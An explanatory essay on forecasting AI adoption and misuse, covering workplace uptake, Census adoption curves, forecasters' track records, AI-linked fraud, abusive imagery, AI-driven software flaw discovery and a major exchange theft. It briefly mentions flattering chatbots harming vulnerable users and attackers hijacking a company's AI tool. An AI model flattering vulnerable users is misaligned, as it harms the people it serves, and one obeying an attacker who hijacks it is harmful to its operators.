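Companies can influence how much their staff use AI even when the model stays the same, for example by changing who tries it first. A commercial property firm in the MIT study tested AI tools on its best brokers, and the trial failed. These brokers had long experience and many contacts, so they needed different things from a tool than beginners did. Less experienced brokers appeared to have more to gain. The threshold model would predict this, because a skilled user may get less value from the same system.

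How much people delegate to a model also varies with the product built around it. In its June report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Users gave it more freedom in Claude Code, a tool for programmers that can also do other work, than in Anthropic's chat and office products. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products but a single request in Claude Code. People often choose stronger models in Claude Code, which could explain part of the difference in ratings, but a gap of 0.26 points remained between conversations that used the same mid-range model. People who choose Claude Code may also be more willing to delegate, so the gap doesn't prove that switching products would change anyone's habits.

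A company could separate these explanations with a randomised experiment. Suppose 3,000 employees have the same AI tool and 35% use it every week. The company randomly divides them into three groups of 1,000. It offers the first a short course, gives the second a better model, and changes nothing for the third. After three months, weekly use is 50% among those offered the course, 37% among those with the better model, and 35% in the third group. Lack of skill would then be holding back far more people than the tool's limited capability. If the better model had raised use to 50%, the capability forecast would look much stronger. The company would need to count everyone it offered the course, including those who skipped it, because the people who attend are probably keener on AI to begin with.

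Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as its employees. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people took up new AI tools. Anthropic is an extreme case, because it makes the tools and employs people who are unusually keen to use them. Employees were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes at the company may have contributed to the rise.

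The bottleneck at Anthropic was human attention. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. For example, if someone's agents work 240 hours a week and each hour produces five minutes of reading, the reading takes 20 hours. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of their agents, a complementary innovation. A model that works twice as fast would produce 40 hours of reading instead of 20, so it would help only if employees could safely check less of its work.

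## Forecasting how fast and where AI will be used

A technology-push forecast extends a trend in capability or price, while a demand-pull forecast starts with customers' unsolved problems, budgets and integration costs.

Suppose a region has 1,000 dental practices, of which 600 spend about $10,000 a year each on insurance billing and 400 spend about $2,000. An AI billing system costs $6,000 a year, including the work of connecting it to the practice's records. It can do 40% of the billing today, and the trend points to 80% in two years. No practice gains from the system today, because the most it could save is $4,000. In two years it will save the 600 higher-spending practices $8,000 each, so they will adopt it. The other 400 never will at that price, because even a perfect system would save them only $2,000. Adoption therefore goes from zero to 600 practices, whereas the capability trend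 alone would suggest that use doubles. In this example, the trend is the better guide to when adoption starts, but billing budgets are the better guide to how many practices eventually adopt the system.

### The dispute over diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restate their view that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that most of the limits on its effects lie outside the technology. They also argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A developer can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but it has diffused only if people use it for long enough and for something that matters. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given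 day.

That example is weaker support for slow diffusion than it looks. People had apparently not known, or not bothered, to pick the thinking model from a menu. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically, and use of these models rose dramatically. The change to the product was enough to increase use, without firms having to reorganise or laws having to change.

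Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of institutional delay are stronger. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious. They also find that AI seldom speeds up the bottleneck in a job, because earlier software has already sped up whatever was easy. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as many documents, each has to answer twice as many, and the case may end no sooner.

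The strongest opposing case starts with the argument from Second Thoughts, described earlier, that capable agents will lower integration costs themselves. Start-ups that use AI freely might then take customers from cautious competitors. AI companies may also use their systems on their own research first. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, AI systems speed up AI research inside one company before most of the economy has changed. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would do little to delay that.

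Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. The threshold model shows how much this matters. In the earlier example, raising capability from 0.5 to 0.9 raised adoption from 10% to 50% of firms, with integration cost fixed at 40. If the system also does more of the integration as it improves, so that the cost shrinks in proportion to what it still can't do, the cost falls from 40 to 8 and adoption reaches 86%. But if three quarters of the cost comes from approvals, liability and other things that no model can change, the total falls only to 32 and adoption reaches 59%. Much of the dispute is therefore about what share of integration cost is technical.

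AI developers still rely on people to integrate their technology. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they also help farmers use AI for advice on spraying pesticide. Detroit Edison similarly offered manufacturers free installation of electric motors.

### What each side expected by now

When the *AI 2027* group asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much as it did in 2025. This has held up well so far for the economy as a whole. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months. In the winter of 2025–26, according to Tabarrok, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The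 answers were nearly the same two years earlier.

*AI 2027* has also done well, on different questions. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which would put the world only two to five months behind it eighteen months after publication. That estimate is a self-assessment, so it deserves some caution. The revenue figures are easier to check. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was actually earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

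Both sides can score well because their forecasts overlapped for these two years. Suppose AI adds 0.1% to GDP in 2025. If the effect grows by 0.1 percentage points every year, it reaches 0.2% in 2026 and 0.6% in 2030. If it doubles every year, it also reaches 0.2% in 2026, but 3.2% in 2030. Small effects in 2026 are evidence against forecasts of large ones by then, but they barely help distinguish these two paths.

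Events inside AI companies are a more serious problem for the slow forecast. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near AI that improves itself, and they conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if researchers achieved it. By August 2026 Anthropic's agents were working far more hours than its employees. People still direct the work, so this isn't self-improvement, but it does show that one condition for the fast forecast, heavy use of AI by the people who build it, was met while most firms had hardly changed.

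### Capability forecasts missed by more than adoption forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates three stages: capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Forecasters' track records have differed greatly across them.

Many of the scored forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies, policy specialists, 60 "superforecasters" (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments), and 1,400 members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later scored his own answers against everyone else's.

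| Kind | Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Capability | Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 (panel medians) | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
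| Use | Share of American work that AI assists, 2025 (most of the panel) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Use | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects | Large effects on GDP or employment by now (most forecasters) | None | None |

The third row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and it doubled before the survey closed.

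Forecasters underestimated both AI's capability and its use, but judging by how early each result came, they were much closer on use. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% more than three years before that. Most of the panel were less optimistic than Todd, so they missed by more. For AI-assisted work, the panel's median forecasts were 4% in 2025 and 8% in 2027. On a smooth path between those figures, it would have reached the actual 5.7% about a year later than it did.

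The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Forecasts of economic effects had no comparable error.

The same person can be good at forecasting a technology and poor at forecasting its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects mostly got the direction of change wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

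Predictions that AI would quickly take over particular kinds of work have often failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five had a verdict by September 2026. The one that succeeded was about capability, predicting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four that failed were about use: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Because the site selects the most prominent predictions, its low success rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters. A prediction can also miss its deadline and come true soon afterwards. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes between six and 18 months.

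The panel's best-known forecast is also about capability. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median forecast date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The panel defines it as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as their labour. The system must be on sale, but the definition doesn't require anyone to have bought it. Forecasting use from these dates therefore requires further assumptions about who would pay up to five times the cost of human labour for it.

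### What the panel expects by 2030

The panel also answered questions about adoption. The last column below gives the yearly growth each forecast requires if the share grows by the same proportion every year until the end of 2030.

| Measure | Starting point | Experts' median for 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American work hours that generative AI assists | 4.1% in late 2024 | 18% | 27% |
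| American rideshare trips in driverless cars | 0.27% in late 2024 | 20% | 105% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% in 2025 | 15% | About 20% |
| Papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI | 3% in 2022 | 30% | 33% |

Later data help check the first row. The share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 28% a year. If that rate continues, the share will be about 19% at the end of 2030, close to the experts' forecast. If the share instead gains the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach only 12%, which is still above the public's median forecast of 10%. Seven quarters of data fit both paths, so the experts' forecast in effect assumes that growth will compound. A small prediction market on the same measure, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in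 2027?*, gave a 52% chance that the share for 2027 would be below 10%.

The driverless forecast is bolder, since it requires driverless cars' share of rideshare trips to double every year for six years. Superforecasters predicted 8% and the public 12%. They had good reason for doubt, because earlier forecasts about self-driving cars have been too optimistic. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have driverless taxis on the road the following year. More than five years later, driverless cars from all companies made less than 0.3% of rideshare trips.

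That delay occurred because the companies could not yet supply a car safe enough to drive alone in most places. Demand already existed, since passengers were paying human drivers for the same journeys. Slow adoption is therefore not always evidence for demand pull. Musk mistook progress in driving for a finished product, and anyone who forecasts use from a capability trend risks doing the same.

### What firms expect of themselves

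Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives because, they argue, nobody can predict AI's effects everywhere, but managers know a good deal about their own firms. This is close to the demand-pull method, in which forecasters ask the people who know the problems, budgets and obstacles, and add up their answers.

The executives expect that over three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4%, raise output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. These figures are roughly consistent, since producing 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people raises output per person by about 1.5%. American executives expect a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. Employees in the United States, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

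So far the effects have been much smaller. Yotzov and colleagues found that only 11% of executives had seen any effect on productivity in the previous three years. If no more than 11% of firms benefited over the next three years, each would need a gain of nearly 13% to produce the forecast average of 1.4%. If half of firms benefited, each would need only 2.8%. The forecast therefore depends on the benefits spreading to many more firms.

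New adopters can't provide much of that spread, because 69% of the firms already use AI and only 75% expect to within three years. Most of the gain would have to come from heavier use by firms that now use AI lightly. The lag between buying computers and benefiting from them makes this plausible, but hopeful managers would predict similar gains from any recent purchase. The forecast can't be scored until the three years end, around the close of 2028.

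Firms' forecasts of their own AI adoption were accurate for the first half of both 2025 and 2026, but since then they seem to have been slightly too low. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months never exceeded 23%, according to the Census Bureau. By early October, 24.6% were using it. These forecasts are partly plans, which helps explain why they are accurate over six months but gives less reason to trust them over three years.

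In spring 2026, 34% of finance and insurance firms used AI and 39% expected to be using it within six months, compared with 14% and 17% in retail. Yet executives in retail, wholesale, accommodation and food services expect larger job cuts from AI than executives elsewhere. If these executives are right, forecasting job losses from current adoption alone would point to the wrong sectors.

### When half of American firms will use AI

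The Census series is long enough for a simple extrapolation. Kent Applied lists the results of every survey that used the broad question. In the two weeks to 16 November 2025, 17.3% of firms had used AI, and in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 322 days later, 24.6% had. The list matches the Bureau's own release where they overlap, with both giving 19.8% for the survey that closed on 3 May.

A logistic curve is a simple S-curve that levels off at a ceiling L. If the share of firms using AI, p, follows this curve, then ln(p / (L − p)) rises by the same amount every year. Once the forecaster has chosen L, two readings of p are enough to find that amount.

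| Step | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | ln(17.3 / 82.7) = −1.56 | ln(17.3 / 42.7) = −0.90 |
| October 2026 | ln(24.6 / 75.4) = −1.12 | ln(24.6 / 35.4) = −0.36 |
| Rise in 322 days (0.88 years) | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Rise per year | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Value when half of firms use AI | ln(50 / 50) = 0 | ln(50 / 10) = 1.61 |
| Years still to go | 1.12 / 0.50 = 2.2 | 1.97 / 0.61 = 3.2 |
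| Date | Late 2028 | Late 2029 |

The curve's ceiling is an assumption about demand. It is the share of businesses that will eventually find a use for AI that is worth its cost. At 100%, that includes every business, even a two-person roofing firm. At 60%, four in ten never find one, and at 40%, the curve never reaches half of businesses.

Forecasters can't tell from the data which ceiling is right, for the same reason that they can't learn much about the ceiling in the Bass model from early sales. Both curves give 20.6% for April 2026, when the actual figure was 19.8%. For October 2027 they give 35.1% and 33.7%, a gap of 1.4 points, which is as much as the Census figure fell from one survey to the next in early 2026. The difference becomes hard to mistake for noise only around October 2028, when the curves give 47% and 42%.

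It is better to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as the number of firms with a task that AI can do and a budget for it. One rough estimate is 75%, the share of surveyed executives who expect their firms to use AI within three years. A ceiling of 75% moves the date to April 2029. But the executives' survey finds far higher adoption than the Census does, so this calculation mixes two measures. The ceiling may also rise as AI improves or becomes easier to integrate, so a forecast that fixes it today could be too pessimistic.

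The date is also sensitive to small changes in the data. With a 100% ceiling, using the survey after the October one (24.2%) as the end point moves the date from December 2028 to April 2029. Using the next survey (25.0%) moves it to early February 2029. Both surveys came after the October change in wording, but ordinary sampling error could easily produce a difference of this size. Starting from late March 2026, after which growth was faster, moves the date to August 2028.

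The choice of measure matters even more. Payment records described by the FRED Blog show that more than half of businesses had adopted AI by September 2026. Willison found that the Census figure for firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. By the same method, these firms would pass 50% in the spring of 2027. Forecasters who give a date for half of firms adopting AI therefore need to specify the firms, survey question and adoption ceiling they used.

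### Telling push from pull in one sector

Technology push can drive one use of AI in a sector while demand pull drives another, so it is best to track a particular task, such as billing in dental practices or preparing tax returns in accounting.

| Observation | Expected if push dominates | Expected if pull dominates |
|---|---|---|
| A better or cheaper model arrives while workloads stay the same | Use rises within months, even for tasks that nobody had paid for | Use rises mainly where there was already a backlog or a large budget |
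| Workloads jump while the models stay the same | Use changes little | Use rises quickly |
| Two groups can buy the same models but have different budgets for the task | Use is similar | The group with the larger budget uses AI much more |

Accounting offers a regular test of whether workload or capability better predicts AI use, because tax deadlines come every year regardless of model releases. If accountants' use of AI rose by 40% in March and April and fell back by June, while a major release in October added 3%, workload would be a much better predictor of their use than capability. Seasonal peaks are better evidence of how intensively firms use AI than of adoption, though, since a firm must already have the tool to use it more at the deadline.

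In health care, nursing and residential care businesses use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services, although both can subscribe to the same models. If nursing homes catch up as the models improve, with no change in their staffing or budgets, limited capability was probably holding them back. If the gap persists, their needs or integration costs are the more likely reason. Across the whole sector, 27.6% of businesses used AI in early October, three percentage points above the national figure, which suggests that regulation does not always delay adoption. However, the Census question covers any business function, so the figure includes clinics that use AI only for their newsletters.

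Records of installation time would test the claim that AI reduces the work needed to integrate it. Suppose a hospital group took 20 weeks to bring an AI system into regular use in 2025, with eight weeks of technical work and 12 weeks of approvals. A similar group does the same in 2027 with a newer model. If the technical work takes one week and approvals still take 12, agents have removed nearly all the technical work, but the total has fallen only to 13 weeks. If approvals also take less time, perhaps because AI prepares the paperwork, the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor consider external are less fixed than they think.

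A forecaster can estimate the national share of trips taken by driverless taxi by multiplying the share of trips that begin where the service operates by the share of those trips it wins. If the service covers a quarter of all trips and wins 30% of them, its national share is 7.5%, close to the superforecasters' 8%. The experts' 20% would require something like covering half of all trips and winning 40% of those. If coverage stays low, companies are failing to reach passengers who might want the service. If the service wins few of the trips it covers, passengers who could take a driverless car are choosing a human driver.

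## Whether misuse follows new capabilities or existing motives

A forecaster can apply the same two methods to crime. If demand pull dominates, AI should spread first among crimes that are already common, such as fraud, and crime statistics should predict misuse reasonably well. If technology push dominates, some harms will be ones that few people had sought to cause before, and past crime is little help in predicting those.

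### The parts of misuse exposure

Exposure to misuse depends on how many people want to do a particular harm, whether they can get an AI system that would help, whether they would already have acted if they had been able to, and how much of the harm banks, software companies, police and potential victims prevent. Access to a system depends on its price, the skill needed to use it and any limits on its release.

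Suppose 1,000 people want to commit a certain fraud and 800 of them already can. An AI model that enabled the other 200 would raise the number of capable fraudsters by 25%. Suppose also that 20 people want to cause mass casualties and none of them can. If the same model enabled one of them, it would add only one offender, but nobody could have foreseen the threat from crime records.

| Misuse | Motive | Access to helpful AI | Was capability missing? | Defence |
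|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | Common | Easy | Seldom, though AI saves labour | Banks, websites and wary victims |
| Faked sexual images | Common | Easy | Partly, because faking used to take skill | Mostly removal after the event |
| Attacks through software flaws | Common among criminals and some governments | Varies with the model | Seldom, because many known flaws go unused | Fixes, often late |
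| Mass-casualty weapons | Very rare | Varies with the model | Usually, along with skill and organisation | Intelligence work and control of materials |

These entries are rough judgements. The evidence is much better for fraud than for weapons.

### AI in fraud complaints

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began counting complaints that mention AI. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. These complaints accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

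| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses with a reported AI link | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Personal data breach | $1,315 million | $19 million | 1.4% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
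| Ransomware | $32 million | None | 0% |

The five crimes in the top rows caused the largest losses overall and the largest AI-linked losses. Among victims aged 60 and over, the same five had already caused the largest losses the year before, in 2024, so a forecaster who knew nothing about AI could have named them from those figures.

This supports demand pull only weakly, because the same five would have ranked highest if AI had turned up at random in 4% of every kind of fraud. The differences in share are more informative. Investment fraud has a far higher AI-linked share than business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. According to the FBI, AI lets investment scammers quickly produce fake celebrity videos and thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. So AI may be more useful for this crime. Its use may also be easier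 to notice, since victims may later learn that a video was fake but have less reason to suspect that AI wrote an email. The FBI believes that many victims never realise AI was involved.

Reported losses did not grow faster after chatbots arrived. They rose by about 57% a year between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total losses rose by 26% in 2025, and would still have risen by 20% without AI, assuming that AI caused all the losses recorded as linked to it and that there were no such losses in 2024. AI's true contribution would be larger if some of its use went unnoticed or if the damage from some crimes appeared elsewhere. For example, the FBI thinks that criminals who use AI to fake job interviews mostly want to get into company networks, so the $13 million that victims reported for employment scams may be a small part of the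 cost.

Misuse that serves an old motive can still be technology push in the strict sense used earlier. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia use trafficked people as forced labour to run many cryptocurrency investment scams. If a model can do some of the writing, each attempt costs less and the groups can make more of them, even though their desire for money hasn't grown. Crime figures would help a forecaster predict where this will happen, but not how much cheaper an attempt will become.

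### Faked and abusive images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove online child sexual abuse imagery, handled 291,730 confirmed reports in 2024, most of them unrelated to AI. Demand for such imagery plainly existed already. AI's role appears to have grown faster or slower depending on which of the charity's figures one uses.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
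|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Reports that contained AI imagery | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,440 | Up about 260-fold |

The top row comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), with the 2024 figure calculated from the 14% rise. The count of reports comes from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the count of videos comes from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). One report can contain many images, so the number of reports can grow much faster than the number of images.

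If the counts of images and videos cover the same material, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,030 to 4,590, while videos went from almost none to thousands. This is probably because offenders moved to video once AI could produce it convincingly. A forecaster could have predicted from existing demand that people would misuse AI in this way, but would have needed to know the state of the technology to predict when video would arrive. The counts also depend on where the charity's analysts look, so a single large find can change them.

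Children are also reporting more faked images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) records 420 such reports to a British removal service in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have come from ordinary editing software. The FBI points out that people have manipulated video and audio for decades, but that almost anyone can now do it well. The new capability lets someone who already wanted to humiliate a classmate do so without knowing how to edit a photograph.

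### More software flaws, but how many more attacks?

Software security offers better evidence for technology push. A reported flaw that could let an attacker into a program normally receives a public number, known as a CVE. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs that year, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker had counted 97,664, more than double its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the new flaws with help from AI, according to Loupia (2026) in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*.

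The timing fits technology push well. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful model for finding software flaws, and Microsoft and OpenAI introduced their own bug-hunting systems in May. Dontje (2026) writes in *There's only so much code*, a post for Cisco's security research unit, Talos, that Microsoft had been publishing about 100 security advisories a month before June. The company published 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Software companies had wanted to find their flaws for decades, so a new need can't explain the sudden jump. Ordinary business adoption of AI, by contrast, has risen smoothly across successive model releases.

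AI is only one cause of the rise in reported software flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that the organisations that assign CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs, and that many open-source programs are getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. Most of the flaws are old. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

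A recorded flaw does no harm by itself, and exposure falls if the software's maker finds and fixes it first. Harm comes from the flaws that attackers exploit, which VulnCheck puts at a steady 1.4% or so of the total. If the total doubles and that share stays the same, companies face twice as many exploited flaws. At 1.4%, the flaws recorded in 2025 would include about 670 that attackers use, and the 100,222 recorded by mid-November 2026 would include about 1,400. (VulnCheck's own count was 1,363.)

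The number may not have doubled, though. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found only 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and that the share of flaws exploited had been as high as 2.7% in late 2023. For the count to reach 1,363 by mid-November, the monthly pace would have had to more than double after June, unless the two counts follow different rules. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a narrower count by Google's researchers, and Talos used the US government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited.

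| Who counted | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Talos, compared with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google, January to August 2026 | Monthly total doubled | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

Google's figures imply a monthly pace about 67% higher than in 2025. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports that by late November, additions to the government's list were running 45% above the 2025 figure. Exploitation rose on all these counts, but by less than discovery.

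A plausible explanation is that attackers already had enough flaws to exploit. They ignored the great majority of those on record, and more flaws don't give a criminal group more staff or more ways to launder money. Flaws found with AI were no more attractive to them. VulnCheck identified 1,061 and could confirm attacks through only 14, or 1.3%. This fits the demand-pull forecast, in which a new capability has little effect if the lack of it wasn't what held attackers back. Some of these flaws may still prove dangerous, since evidence of an attack often appears long after the flaw is public, and the main bug-hunting systems had been running for only two or three months.

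Attackers seem to have become faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Part of that fall could be a statistical effect, because a surge in new flaws makes the exploited ones younger on average. But Google's researchers also think attackers may be using AI to turn published flaws into working attacks instead of looking for undiscovered ones. In one case, an AI agent built by a security company discovered a serious flaw in widely used remote-access software. One group was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more were doing so by the end of the week.

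### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, 2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism described in November, found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

How much the AI mattered is open to dispute. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the AI tool, which Binance itself had adopted. The other steps needed no AI, and on Segal's account the attackers' motive and most of their methods were old.

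If the thieves could have got in some other way, AI changed how they got in but not how much was lost. If the tool had access that no single employee had, it may have made the theft possible. Only a detailed account of the thieves' other options would show which is true. In either case, the number of offenders using AI would have predicted the theft poorly, because the thieves got in through a lawful company's use of AI. VulnCheck has found similar exposure elsewhere, with 28 exploited flaws in AI systems themselves. Such attacks should become more common as businesses connect AI to their accounts and records, even if criminals' own tools never improve.

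### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Slow adoption is often a reason to expect less harm from AI, since a system that nobody uses can't do much damage. But if defenders are the ones adopting it slowly, we should expect more harm.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws by early November, and that the company had marked 217 of them as fixed. Since September, the company had added nearly 12,000 candidates and recorded 15 fixes.

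The true gap is smaller than those figures suggest, because most of the candidates are unconfirmed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that reviewers had checked 6,376 and that Anthropic had marked 5,087 as disclosed. Dividing the 217 fixes by the 5,087 disclosed candidates gives a fairer rate of about 4%. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without recording the fix publicly.

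Even so, people can't check findings as fast as the models produce them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's bottleneck is its capacity to check findings by hand. VulnCheck complains that the new service passes this checking on to the volunteers who maintain free software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they weren't real security flaws. Since late October they have handled all but the most serious reports in public so that more people can help.

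Suppose a project's volunteers can fix ten flaws a week and used to receive ten reports a week. If AI raises the number of genuine reports to 25 a week, the backlog grows by 15 a week and reaches 300 after 20 weeks. An attacker with a similar model could find some of the same flaws before the volunteers fix them. The volunteers would gain more from help with repairs than from a better model for finding flaws.

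A fix protects only those who install it. In 2025, a hospital that needed 100 days to test and install a fix would have finished 20 days before the median attack on an exploited flaw, but in the first half of 2026 it would have finished 20 days after. The US government's cybersecurity agency now wants federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

Integration is also harder for the hospital than for its attacker. The hospital must check that a fix won't disable its equipment, while a criminal can try something that fails 99 times in 100. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change rests largely on approvals, liability and the need for reliability. These restrain lawful organisations much more than criminals, so the obstacles that delay AI's benefits can also cause defenders to fall behind attackers.

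### Predictions that ran ahead of use

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) observed that many people had thought AI manipulation of elections was imminent, but that it had not materialised. The absence of such manipulation counts against a simple push forecast, because language models could write political messages cheaply. It also fits poorly with a simple pull forecast, because campaigns and foreign governments have always wanted to sway voters. One possible reason is that writing propaganda was always easier than getting voters to see it and change their minds.

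The spread of AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some vulnerable users surprised most observers. No one had to intend these harms, so a list of criminal motives would not have included them. They illustrate technology push better than most crimes do, although they are more side effects of ordinary use than misuse.

Weapons programmes show that a motive and technical knowledge don't guarantee a working capability. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill large numbers of people. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it had hoped. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the poor results of several bioweapons efforts, including some by governments, to problems with organisation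 and tacit skill, which people learn through practice and can't easily write down. Secrecy kept specialists apart, which made this skill harder to pass on.

AI could weaken this barrier by answering questions that a novice would otherwise ask an experienced colleague. But advice can't replace all hands-on practice, and it does little to help a group whose members distrust one another.

### When one offender is enough

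All the statistics so far describe typical offenders, who matter most when harm comes from many small crimes. Severe misuse may need only one person or group to succeed. The Binance theft alone cost about seven times as much as all the AI-linked losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The share of criminals who use AI is almost useless for forecasting an attack that could kill thousands.

Suppose 100 amateurs a year attempt such an attack, which has five stages, and each person has a 10% chance of completing each stage. Each person's chance of success is 1 in 100,000, and the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is about 0.1% a year. The table shows how these chances change with help from AI.

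| What AI does | One person's chance | Chance that anyone succeeds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Makes one stage certain | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Raises every stage from 10% to 40% | About 1 in 100 | 64% |

About 99 of every 100 attempts in the bottom row still fail, so researchers studying typical offenders would conclude that AI had hardly helped them. The example also shows why the need for tacit skill and organisation has given so much protection. Help with a single stage leaves the others as hard as before, whereas the gains from moderate help with every stage multiply.

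The absence of past attacks is weak evidence against this kind of risk. The chance of going ten years without an attack would be about 90% if the annual risk were 1%, and still about 35% if it were 10%.

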